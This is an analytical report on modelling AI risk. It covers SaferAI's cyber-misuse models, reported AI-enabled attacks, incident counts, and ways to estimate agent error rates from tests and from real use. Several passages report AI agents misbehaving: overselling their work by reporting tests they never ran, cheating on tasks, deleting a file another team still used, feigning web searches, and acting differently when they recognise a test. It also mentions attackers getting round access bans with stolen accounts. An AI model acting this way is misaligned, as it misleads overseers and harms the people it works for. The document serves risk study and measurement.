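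The analyst has to decide what counts as one attempt. A fraudster who emails 1,000 people has run one campaign but approached 1,000 targets. If AI lets the fraudster email 2,000 people in one campaign, a count of campaigns will not show the increase.

### How SaferAI built its cyber risk models

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out SaferAI's general method, which splits risk into four factors: the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success, and the damage per success. The method separates actors from attempts because AI can both give more people a reason to attack and let existing attackers work faster.

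In December 2025, SaferAI published nine models of cyberattacks built this way. They cover phishing by amateurs, data theft, the sale of stolen access, attacks that overload a service, ransomware (which locks files until the victim pays) against small and large firms, disruption of small and large infrastructure sites, and espionage by states.

For each scenario, the researchers first estimated the four factors in a world without useful AI, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed the estimates. To test whether such reviews were careful, the researchers secretly changed 3 of the 12 probabilities they gave one reviewer, who objected to all three.

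They then estimated how AI would change each factor, measuring capability by scores on two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Experts estimated what each factor would be if attackers had an AI model that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. They repeated this for about five levels of difficulty.

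Nine human experts made these estimates for a scenario of ransomware against small firms. The scenario had ten factors to estimate because the success probability has several steps. Each expert gave 50 estimates, discussed them with the others, and then gave 50 more. The exercise cost about $10,000 and took eight weeks. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds.

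Each expert gave a best guess and a range. The researchers combined the answers using Monte Carlo sampling, in which a computer draws a value for each factor from an expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results indicates how uncertain the total is.

### What the models estimated

With the best AI of late 2025, estimated harm was higher in seven of the nine scenarios. Phishing by amateurs had the largest proportional increase. The two exceptions were ransomware against large firms and espionage by states, where the simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead or hinder skilled attackers.

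Part of the fall in those two scenarios probably comes from how SaferAI calculates the mean. For quantities such as the number of actors, it uses (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest)/6. Suppose an expert's best guess without AI is 10 actors, with a range of 0 to 100. The mean is about 23. If the best guess with AI is 12, with a range of 5 to 25, the mean is 13. The mean falls despite the higher best guess only because the second range is narrower. SaferAI found that its simulated experts often gave ranges that were too narrow.

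Volume and efficacy did not always rise together. In the data theft scenario, AI did not improve the chance of success, but volume uplift was among the largest of the nine, so total harm rose. In ransomware against large firms, the chance of success rose but total harm fell. An analyst who measured only AI's effect on the chance of success would have got the direction of the change in total harm wrong in both cases.

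SaferAI also divided the change in each scenario among the four factors, according to the logarithm of each factor's growth. No factor contributed the most in every scenario. The number of attempts per actor never contributed the most, because the simulated experts expected fear of the police or lack of infrastructure to hold attackers back.

That result depends heavily on the simulated experts' estimates. In the one scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so if a simulated expert's figures for actors, attempts and damage were all 70% lower, the estimated harm would be 97% lower (1 − 0.3³).

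The human experts also disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Two experts' probabilities can differ by at most 1, but there is no such limit on how far apart their estimates of the number of attackers can be. One expert estimated a factor at a third of its value without AI, apparently because they overlooked that value. Experts therefore know least about the number of actors and attempts, which is the part of a misuse model that wider use of AI affects most directly.

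### Changes since October 2025

SaferAI used benchmark scores from October 2025, when the best models it considered solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) left Cybench out of its model in July 2026 because scores had reached about 93%. A benchmark near its maximum score can't measure further progress, so any factor tied to it stops rising even if attackers get better tools. The effect on SaferAI's total may be modest, since its estimates for small-firm ransomware depended much more on BountyBench.

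Anterola and colleagues instead use a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed the whole attack in none of 10 runs, while Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, completed it in 6. They caution that this doesn't directly measure how often real attacks succeed, but it is a closer substitute than separate exercises because a model has to carry out the steps in sequence.

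From this they estimate that unrestricted public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to worldwide cyber losses, which they put at $500 billion a year without AI. They chose most of the inputs themselves, and the true baseline could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so the $68 billion is an illustration. About 73% of the increase comes from low-skill, high-volume attacks such as phishing, but that share also depends on how they divided the $500 billion among types of attack.

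### When success attracts attackers

In SaferAI's models, a benchmark score can change both the success probability and the number of actors, but the two are not directly linked. Real attackers, like ordinary users, have an adoption threshold. If an attack earns $10,000 when it succeeds and costs $250 in time and equipment, it is profitable only above a success rate of 2.5%. A rise from 2% to 3% could therefore attract many people who had not found the attack worthwhile.

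If the number of actors grows in proportion to the probability of success, a 1.5-fold rise in that probability multiplies the number of successful attacks by 1.5² = 2.25. To avoid double counting, an analyst should add this effect only if the experts' estimates of actor numbers don't already include it.

The missing link matters most when defences change. If better defences halve the success probability, SaferAI's model halves the number of successful attacks. But some attackers would also give up, so the actual number could fall further. Others might switch to easier targets, and those attacks would appear in a different scenario.

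Dependence between factors also affects the average when the factors are only uncertain. Suppose two cases are equally likely. In one, 500 actors succeed 1% of the time, and in the other, 1,500 actors succeed 3% of the time. With 10 attempts per actor, the totals are 50 and 450 successful attacks, for an average of 250. Multiplying the average number of actors (1,000) by 10 attempts and the average success probability (2%) gives only 200. SaferAI's sampling avoids part of this error because each draw takes all its values from the same expert, so if an expert gives high figures for both factors, those figures are used in the same draw.

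Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how the number of actors varies with the probability of success, although one would expect more attempts when success is more likely. In response to criticism, SaferAI's researchers said that they could model such links with copulas, statistical functions that make uncertain quantities rise and fall together. But each copula needs more parameters, which the experts would also have to estimate, and the researchers weren't sure that the benefit would outweigh the harm from bad estimates.

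Critics have also suggested asking experts for the total damage, since an expert can allow for attackers' and defenders' reactions without putting them in a formula. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that experts who give only a total may each be imagining a different scenario. A single total also can't show whether the harm comes from more attackers or from better attacks. SaferAI hopes to use both methods and compare the results, which seems right, because a large gap would suggest that the formula left out a reaction.

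### Access and defence

SaferAI also assumes in its models that every attacker can use the AI's full abilities. In practice, a provider may refuse dangerous requests or ban the account. The researchers left out these safeguards because people could still get round them in leading models, but they say a later version could include the probability that an attacker gets access as a multiplier.

That probability should multiply only the increase due to AI. In the table above, AI raises successful attacks from 200 to 468 a year, an increase of 268. If a quarter of actual and potential attackers get access, the total is 200 + 0.25 × 268 = 267. Multiplying the whole 468 by 0.25 gives 117, fewer than the 200 expected without AI, because this calculation assumes that attackers without access make no attacks.

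Anterola and colleagues include an access term that equals 1 when anyone can use the model through its provider. It is lower when access is restricted and can exceed 1 when anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. In their example, access would have to fall to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. They have no measurements of how well real restrictions work, so they offer the 1.5% figure as a target for auditors to test.

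Defenders can use AI too, but neither model includes this in its main estimates. SaferAI kept defences fixed because it expected that attackers would probably adopt AI faster. Anterola and colleagues calculated that if better defence removed half of the added harm from low-skill attacks, their $68 billion estimate would fall to $43 billion. If it removed all of that harm, about $18 billion would remain from more skilled attackers. AI defences that also stopped skilled attackers would reduce the harm further.

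### Misuse reported in 2026

Most public figures on AI-enabled attacks don't separate the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the success rate. *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026) reports the security company's finding that such attacks nearly doubled in a year. *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (CBS News, 2026) describes how common AI has become in ransomware attacks. Neither figure establishes that AI caused more attacks. If there were 1,000 attacks in each of two years, and the share using AI rose from 42% to 84%, AI-enabled attacks would double while the total stayed the same.

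THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports that AI is increasing the speed and scale of attacks without replacing the methods defenders already know. This supports SaferAI's choice to start from familiar kinds of attack and adjust their numbers. But the greater scale could come from more actors or from more attempts by the same actors.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) gives some evidence on what individual attackers can do, from 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The share that the company rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Use of AI also moved towards later, harder stages of an attack. The least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so AI may be giving beginners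 abilities they used to lack.

Anthropic found these accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations, and studied only those with enough detail, so they are not a random sample of attackers. The ratio of higher-risk to lower-risk accounts rose about 2.6-fold, from 33:67 to 56:44. If Anthropic had become 2.6 times better at finding higher-risk accounts relative to lower-risk ones, that alone could explain the rise. The risk ratings also don't measure how often attacks succeeded, and the number of attackers can't be inferred from a count of banned accounts.

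Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In some of them, individuals ran campaigns against several victims that Anthropic judged would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. This means that more people are now able to attack, though the number who do so has not necessarily risen.

The evidence for more attempts per actor is more direct. One actor used AI to attack about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, and another group's agents kept working while their operators were away. These cases cast doubt on SaferAI's finding that attempts per actor is never the largest factor. Anterola and colleagues also note that if AI runs attacks by itself, the number of attempts may depend more on the AI's capability than on the number of attackers. The simulated experts cited fear of detection,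 but attackers who hide their identity by using other people's accounts may fear it less.

Several of the operations succeeded, but Anthropic doesn't report how many attempts failed, so a success rate can't be calculated. The actor who attacked the 30 companies wanted access to an unreleased Claude model and never got it. Some cases suggest that AI increases the damage from each successful attack rather than the success rate. One attacker broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Break-ins of this kind happened before AI, but Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all the work in this one.

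The cases also show that access matters, and that attackers can get around restrictions on it. One campaign ran for a month entirely on access stolen from legitimate customers, so banning the attacker's own accounts would not have stopped it. But Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, which have stronger safeguards. Some misuse may have escaped notice, but SaferAI's assumption that attackers have full use of the best AI was probably too pessimistic for these models.

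Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so a risk model can't take rates from them. A security company that protects a fixed group of customers could provide better data by counting distinct attackers, all their attempts and the attempts that succeed. It would still miss attackers who chose other targets, and it might count one person with several accounts as several attackers. But it could tell whether successful attacks doubled because there were twice as many attempts or because attempts succeeded twice as often.

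## Estimating rates separately from usage

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). We can't tell from these counts alone how incidents per use changed, because that depends on how much use grew. If use also grew by 55%, incidents per use stayed the same. If use doubled, incidents per use fell by 22%, and if it grew tenfold, they fell by 84%.

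### What the incident collections count

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a separate monitor that records many more incidents than the AI Incident Database. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the monitor has recently averaged more than 300 incidents a month and counted 435 in one month at the start of 2026, more than the database recorded in all of 2025. A gap this large must come mainly from differences in how the two collections find and define incidents.

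Booth (2026) describes the AI Incident Database as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports, so a harm usually enters it only if a journalist reports it and someone adds the report. In terms of the main equation, the database's count of harms is N × r × the safeguard failure probabilities × the share of harms that reach the database. If that share rose from 1% to 1.55%, the count would rise by 55% even if AI and its use stayed the same.

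Editors' priorities also affect the count. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports 108 new entries between November 2025 and January 2026. The batch for May to July 2026 had 148, but Atherton explains that it included older cases and a concentrated collection of reporting from Kosovo. The 37% increase therefore does not measure growth in harm. Totals for past years also keep changing (Our World in Data, *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, 2025), so a recent year may look safer than it was. The AI Incident Database publishes the time between each incident and its first report, which could help analysts correct for this.

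*Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and its compilers add new cases as they find them. The list is evidence of what agents can do wrong, but it doesn't show how often they do it.

Adoption figures can't replace data on the number of actions, because they count users. Stanford HAI reports that generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years and that 88% of organisations use AI. Both figures are already above 50%, so neither can double.

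### Poisson regression with exposure

The standard way to separate a rate from usage is Poisson regression, a statistical method for counts of events. The analyst collects event counts for several models or periods, along with the exposure for each, and fits this equation:

**log(expected events) = log(N) + a + β × c**

The logarithms are natural, and c is capability, measured on any suitable scale. The equation is the same as expected events = N × e^(a + βc), so e^(a + βc) is the event rate r. The constant a sets the rate when c is zero. Each extra unit of capability multiplies the rate by e^β, so the rate halves if β = −0.69 and doesn't change if β = 0.

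The analyst fixes the coefficient of log(N) at one, because twice as many actions at the same rate produce twice as many events. If the analyst estimated the coefficient from the data instead, the fit could attribute some of capability's effect to use, because the two usually rise together.

Suppose a new model is one unit more capable than the old one, and incidents triple while usage grows sixfold.

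| | Old model | New model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure, N | 20 million actions | 120 million actions | 6 |
| Initiating events | 200 | 600 | 3 |
| Event rate, r | 0.00001 | 0.000005 | 0.5 |

When the equation includes exposure, β is log(0.5) = −0.69, which means the new model is half as likely to err per action. Without exposure, the coefficient is log(3) = +1.10, because total errors tripled. The difference, 1.79, is log(6), which corresponds to the sixfold growth in use.

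The coefficient of +1.10 correctly describes how total events changed as capability rose. Reading it as a change in the rate would be wrong, as would multiplying the result by the growth in use, which the coefficient already includes. It also forecasts poorly if the pace of adoption changes. If the next model is one unit more capable but use only doubles, the equation with exposure predicts no change in events (2 × 0.5 = 1), while the equation without exposure predicts that events will triple again.

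Small counts leave β very uncertain. With 200 and 600 events, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.43 to 0.59. With 2 and 6 events on the same exposures, it runs from 0.10 to 2.5, so the rate could have fallen by 90% or more than doubled. Clustering also widens the interval. If events always come in groups of four, the interval for 200 and 600 events becomes 0.36 to 0.69.

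The events counted should be initiating events from logs, because counting only the harms that got past the safeguards would mix changes in r with changes in b. The measure of exposure must also keep the same meaning over time. If newer models use twice as many tokens per action, the error rate per token will halve even if the error rate per action stays the same.

### Rates from real use

AI companies have data on both the events and the number of uses. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk that the conversation would leave users with false beliefs or value judgements that were not their own, or acting against their own values. The most common severe form was potential distortion of reality, for example when Claude confirmed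 a delusion. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day at the researchers' assumed volume of 100 million conversations a day.

This figure counts risky conversations, not harms. Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.048% of conversations that the user had adopted a distorted belief. They consider this a lower bound because people may never return to report what happened. Language models classified the conversations, and the first screening step missed about a tenth of the relevant ones.

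The rate varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. If a tenth of all conversations moved from software to relationships, the overall rate would rise by at least about 0.7 percentage points, even if the model did not change.

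OpenAI has published rates for successive models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The table gives the number of responses per 100,000 that contained some kinds of disallowed content.

| Content | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
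| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

Only the last two rates fell with every release, and the rate for hate more than tripled from the first model to the last. A single β for "misbehaviour" would hide these differences. The data exclude business accounts, software that calls the models directly, and conversations with attached files, so the rates may not apply to those uses.

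OpenAI's figures are per response, while Anthropic's are per conversation, which can contain dozens of responses. Anthropic's 0.076%, or 76 per 100,000 conversations, is therefore not directly comparable to GPT-5.4's 63.4 per 100,000 responses for harassment, though the numbers look similar.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from the research group Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions. In 1.8% of them, the agent seriously oversold its work, for instance by reporting tests it had never run. If these sessions had about 40 actions each, like typical Claude Code sessions, the rate is roughly one case per 2,200 actions. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of another kind of misconduct, so there can be far fewer independent observations than sessions. The study also can't rank models, because people used different models for different work.

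### How tests differ from deployment

Tests have a known denominator, the number of runs. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

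Multiplying these percentages by the number of real tasks would not give a forecast, because the score is an equally weighted average over 25 scenarios, and real work contains far more of some situations than others. Suppose an agent cheats 60% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24, which gives it a score of 2.4%. It would cheat on 12% of real tasks if situations like that one made up a fifth of its work, but on only 0.06% if they made up a thousandth.

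Models can also often distinguish tests from real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own work into these two categories. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, which would make the measured rate too low. But developers often choose test questions because they provoke bad behaviour, which would make the measured rate too high. Both effects probably vary in size between tests, so no standard correction exists.

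To get closer to real conditions, Williams and colleagues take real conversations with an older model, cut them off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next response. GPT-5.2 labelled only 5.1% of these replays as tests, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The predicted rates were off by a median factor of 1.5.

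Some errors were much larger. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for the answer. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the rate after release was 35.2, mostly because the simulated environment differed from the real one. Overall, the method did not beat simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but it did better in most of the categories where rates changed by at least half.

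OpenAI also replayed about 120,000 sessions of its employees' work with coding agents, using another AI model to simulate the responses of files, networks and other tools. GPT-5.5 misbehaved more often than GPT-5.4 in most categories. Higher capability therefore doesn't guarantee a negative β, even when the tasks are the same.

### When a test finds nothing

A test with no failures doesn't establish that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ, or about e^(−rn). This chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. The table applies this bound to the old model's 20 million actions a year.

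| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the rate | Events a year at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.001 | 20,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.00001 | 200 |
| 60 million | 0.00000005 | 1 |

Even 300,000 trials without a failure would be barely enough to rule out, at the 95% level, a rate higher than the old model's. The bound assumes that the trials resemble real use and that testers notice every failure. If they notice only 70% of failures, the bound rises from 3/n to 4.3/n, where n is the number of trials. The uncertainty is larger still when trials repeat the same tasks, because a thousand runs of ten tasks are not a thousand independent samples of what users do.

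The bound is higher when testers don't know what they are looking for. Williams and colleagues assumed that they would reliably find a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 responses, they could rule out only new kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000, a bound of 20/n instead of 3/n. At 100 million responses a day, a slightly rarer kind that they missed could occur more than 2,800 times a day.

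OpenAI says its replays can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of 1 million conversations, but it would happen about ten times a day in a system that handles 100 million conversations daily.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to get information from tests that produce no failures. A model's answers to the same question vary, so each question has some probability of producing the bad behaviour, even if it has not done so yet. The researchers call this the question's elicitation probability. They estimate it for each question in a test, then study how the highest value grows as the test gets larger.

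They found that, for the riskiest questions, the negative logarithm of this probability follows a power law, which means it shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of questions grows by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The negative logarithm has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 questions and 1.8 for 100,000, giving probabilities of about 1 in 460 and 1 in 60. A developer who saw no failures among the first 1,000 questions would therefore have good reason to expect some in wider use.

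Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten highest probabilities in each test. When they used 900 questions to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of a problem, but a factor of ten in r is larger than most of the effects in this risk model. The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale, and the test and deployment questions came from the same source. The method therefore predicts what happens when people ask more questions of the same kind, but it doesn't account for a better model leading them to ask for something new.

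For even rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, citing Jones's work and a 2026 paper on tail risks by Angell and colleagues. Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, and only in the riskiest 1% of them. A test of 1 million conversations from that 1% should find about ten failures, a rate of 1 in 100,000. Dividing by 100 gives the overall rate of 1 in 10 million. But if some failures happen in conversations that looked safe, the test will miss them and the estimate will be too low.

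### Separating capability from time

Even perfect counts of events and actions would not establish that capability caused a change in the rate. A company usually replaces its old model for nearly everyone at once, and in the months around the release it may also change its instructions to the model, its filters or its prices. Users also change what they ask for. In a regression with one model per period, capability rises steadily with the date, so β includes the effects of everything else that changed.

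Sharma and colleagues faced this problem when they studied conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Disempowerment potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the increase took place over several months, and the researchers could not separate the new models' effect from changes in who gave ratings and how people used Claude. Better models may also have raised the measured rate by reducing other complaints. If 50 of 1,000 rated conversations show disempowerment potential and better models eliminate 200 ratings about simple failures, the share rises from 5% to 6.25% even though the number of conversations with disempowerment potential hasn't changed.

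Rates also change while the model stays the same. In the OpenAI data, the rate for a typical category varied more within a single deployment than between successive models, though updates to the company's instructions may explain some of this. Someone comparing the week before a release with the week after could therefore mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the new model.

Staggered access would help most. Suppose a company gives a new model to a random half of its customers and leaves the rest on the old one for two months. Errors in the old-model group fall from 10 to 8 per million actions because the company has improved its instructions. Errors in the new-model group fall from 10 to 4. A before-and-after comparison would attribute a 60% reduction to the new model, but comparing the groups over the same weeks gives 50%. The trial would also measure how the new model changes N.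 If customers who have it take twice as many actions, each customer has as many errors as with the old model. Two months may be too short to capture slower changes in use. Giving access to selected customers, as with Claude Mythos Preview, is a weaker test because they may differ from everyone else.

The 50% in this example still combines the change in reliability with any change in the work, because customers may give the new model harder tasks. Running both models on a fixed set of tasks isolates the change in reliability. The set should include tasks from before and after the release. Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from both its own users and GPT-5.2's, and found that the change in conversations alone would have caused an error of at most about 2.5-fold in any category. The error could be larger for a new model that leads people to delegate very different work.

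Outside researchers can do some of this with public data. Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.4-fold, which is surprisingly good for conversations that old. With recent private data, it was 1.75-fold. The comparison covered only chat, so the result may not hold for agents.

Outsiders can't tell from public conversations how much people use each model, so companies would also have to publish usage by task class. Companies may not want competitors to know their totals, but outsiders don't need the totals to estimate β. If a company reported only that an index of its agents' irreversible actions had risen from 100 to 600, the unknown scale would change a but not β. Outsiders would still need event counts that the company had collected in the same way throughout, and they would need the actual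 number of actions to calculate r itself.

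## Combining the terms in one model

Capability can change every term of the equation, so all the terms in one calculation should describe the same level of capability. An analyst who combines next year's usage with this year's safeguard failure probabilities gets a total that fits neither year. The solution is to calculate the harms separately for each level:

1. Choose a capability level and a date.
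2. For each task class, estimate how many actions agents will take in a year (N) and how often an action will be an initiating event (r).
3. Estimate each safeguard's failure probability (b) at the workload and error rate that N and r imply.
4. Multiply the terms within each class and add up the classes.
5. Repeat for other capability levels, and average the totals according to how likely each level is.

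The calculation needs a date because people may use the same model far more a year after its release than in the first month. The b terms come after N and r because reviewers catch a smaller share of errors when they have too much to check or when errors are rare.

Murray and colleagues also fix the capability level first, by asking experts about a model that can solve test tasks up to a certain difficulty. The analyst then interpolates the values between the tested levels. A weakness is that the experts have to infer what else such a model could do, so two of them may picture quite different models from the same test task.

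The final averaging step is for models whose capability is still uncertain, such as one a company plans to release next year. Once the company has measured the model's capability, the analyst can use the total for that level, though usage and error rates will still be uncertain.

### From capability to harm

A dependency graph has an arrow from each quantity to every quantity it directly affects. Here, capability directly affects the event rate, adoption, autonomy and the detection probability. Adoption affects the number and kinds of tasks people hand over. Autonomy affects the actions per task and the review coverage. N depends on the number of tasks and the actions per task. N and r also directly affect the detection probability. Harm depends on N, r and the b terms.

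Capability therefore affects N only through adoption and autonomy. Keeping these two steps separate lets the analyst include their other causes, such as price and default settings. The analyst can also calculate what happens when a deployer (a company that puts the model to use) limits adoption or autonomy without changing the model, for example by capping the number of tasks or requiring approval for more actions. A formula that made N a direct function of capability would have no term for these limits.

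Murray and colleagues use a graph of this kind, called a Bayesian network, in which each quantity's probabilities depend on the values of the quantities that have arrows pointing to it. If one cause affects several steps, such as an attacker's skill, they recommend adding it as a separate quantity with an arrow to each step, and capability has that role here.

### A new model in place of the old one

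The old model from the first example caused 200 initiating events and 22 harms a year. Suppose a more capable model replaces it. The table compares the two, again with invented numbers.

| Term | Old model | New model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks per year | 1 million | 3 million | 3 |
| Actions per task | 20 | 40 | 2 |
| Exposure, N | 20 million | 120 million | 6 |
| Event rate, r | 0.00001 | 0.000004 | 0.4 |
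| Initiating events per year | 200 | 480 | 2.4 |
| Review coverage | 80% | 60% | 0.75 |
| Detection probability | 70% | 60% | 0.86 |
| Review fails, b₁ | 0.44 | 0.64 | 1.45 |
| Backup fails, b₂ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Harms per year | 22 | 76.8 | 3.5 |

The new model makes 60% fewer errors per action, but its agents take six times as many actions, so initiating events rise from 200 to 480 a year. Review stops only 36% of them (0.6 × 0.6), so 307 reach the backup, up from 88. The backup still fails on about a quarter of the events that reach it, which now means 77 failures a year.

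The new model looks safer per action, with harms falling from 1.1 to 0.64 per million actions, but less safe per task, with harms rising from 22 to 25.6 per million tasks.

The example so far has put all the work in one task class. Suppose now that 0.8% of the old model's actions are irreversible, as in the earlier example, and 8% of the new model's are. The backup can't help with irreversible actions, and r is the same in both classes. Irreversible harms then rise from 0.7 to 24.6 a year, a factor of 35, and the total rises from 22.5 to 95.2.

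For the single class, the next table shows what the deployer could achieve by limiting adoption, autonomy or both. Limiting autonomy here means keeping the old 20 actions per task and 80% coverage.

| Limit on the new model | Actions per year | Review fails | Harms per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 million | 0.64 | 76.8 |
| Adoption: 1 million tasks | 40 million | 0.64 | 25.6 |
| Autonomy: 20 actions per task, 80% coverage | 60 million | 0.52 | 31.2 |
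| Both | 20 million | 0.52 | 10.4 |

The same model causes from 10 to 77 harms a year, depending on how the deployer uses it. The true range may be wider, because reviewers with less to check would probably catch more than 60% of the errors. With both limits in place, however, the agents do a third as many tasks and people spend more time on each one.

### How much each change contributed

Multiplying the four changes gives 3 × 2 × 0.4 × 1.45 ≈ 3.5. An analyst can divide the increase among them by taking logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. SaferAI did the same with its attack scenarios.

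| Change | Ratio | Natural logarithm | Share of the increase | Harms per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More tasks | 3 | 1.099 | 88% | +48.2 |
| More actions per task | 2 | 0.693 | 55% | +30.4 |
| Lower event rate | 0.4 | −0.916 | −73% | −40.2 |
| Weaker review | 1.45 | 0.375 | 30% | +16.4 |
| Total | 3.5 | 1.250 | 100% | +54.8 |

Changing the terms one at a time gives contributions that depend on the order. If the number of tasks triples first, harms rise by 44, from 22 to 66. If it triples last, they rise by 51.2, from 25.6 to 76.8. Using logarithms gives a contribution of 48.2 in any order. With several task classes, the analyst does the logarithmic calculation for each class and adds up the last column, because the logarithm of a sum doesn't split into separate terms.

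There is no single correct way to divide the increase in b₁ from weaker review between coverage and detection, because b₁ is one minus their product. If coverage falls first, its fall raises b₁ by a factor of 1.32, and the fall in detection then raises it by a further factor of 1.10. If detection falls first, the factors are 1.18 for detection and 1.23 for coverage. Coverage contributes more in either order.

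The shares also don't predict how many harms a deployer would prevent by reversing one change. Going back to 1 million tasks would prevent 51.2 harms, not 48.2. If people brought more tasks because the agents had become more autonomous, limiting autonomy would also reduce the number of tasks and so prevent more harm than the rows for actions and review suggest.

### The break-even event rate

For harms to stay at 22 a year, the fall in r has to cancel the growth in exposure and the weakening of review:

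**new r / old r = 1 / (ratio of N × ratio of b)**

With the numbers above, this is 1/(6 × 1.45), or about 0.11. The new model would have to err at about 11% of the old rate, or once in roughly 870,000 actions. It actually errs at 40% of the old rate, which is a 60% reduction instead of the required 89%. In the regression from the last section, if the new model is one unit more capable than the old, β would have to be about −2.17 instead of −0.92.

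The break-even rate depends on decisions outside the model. If review stayed as good as before, r would break even at 17% of its old value. If the number of tasks also stayed the same and only the actions per task doubled, r would break even at 50%.

The deployer could also try to return to 22 harms by improving one safeguard. If it improved review, review would have to stop 82% of errors, which is impossible at 60% coverage even if reviewers catch every error they look at. If it improved the backup instead, the backup would have to fail about once in 14 attempts rather than once in 4. Without better safeguards, the deployer would have to limit the new model to about 860,000 tasks a year to reach 22 harms. That is fewer tasks than the old model performed, because the new model causes more harm per task.

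### Averaging over capability

Suppose an analyst thinks next year's model is equally likely to be like the old one or the new one. The expected number of harms is then the average of the two totals, (22 + 76.8)/2 = 49.4.

As in the misuse example, averaging the terms before multiplying them gives the wrong answer. The average frequency is (200 + 480)/2 = 340 initiating events a year. The safeguards together fail with probability 0.44 × 0.25 = 0.11 in the old case and 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.16 in the new one, for an average of 0.135. Multiplying the averages gives 45.9, which is 3.5 too low.

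The missing 3.5 is the covariance of the frequency (F) and the probability (P), a measure of how far they rise and fall together:

**mean of F × P = mean of F × mean of P + covariance of F and P**

In the old case, the frequency is 140 below its average and the probability is 0.025 below its average. In the new case, both are above average by the same amounts. The product of the two differences is 3.5 in each case, so the covariance is 3.5.

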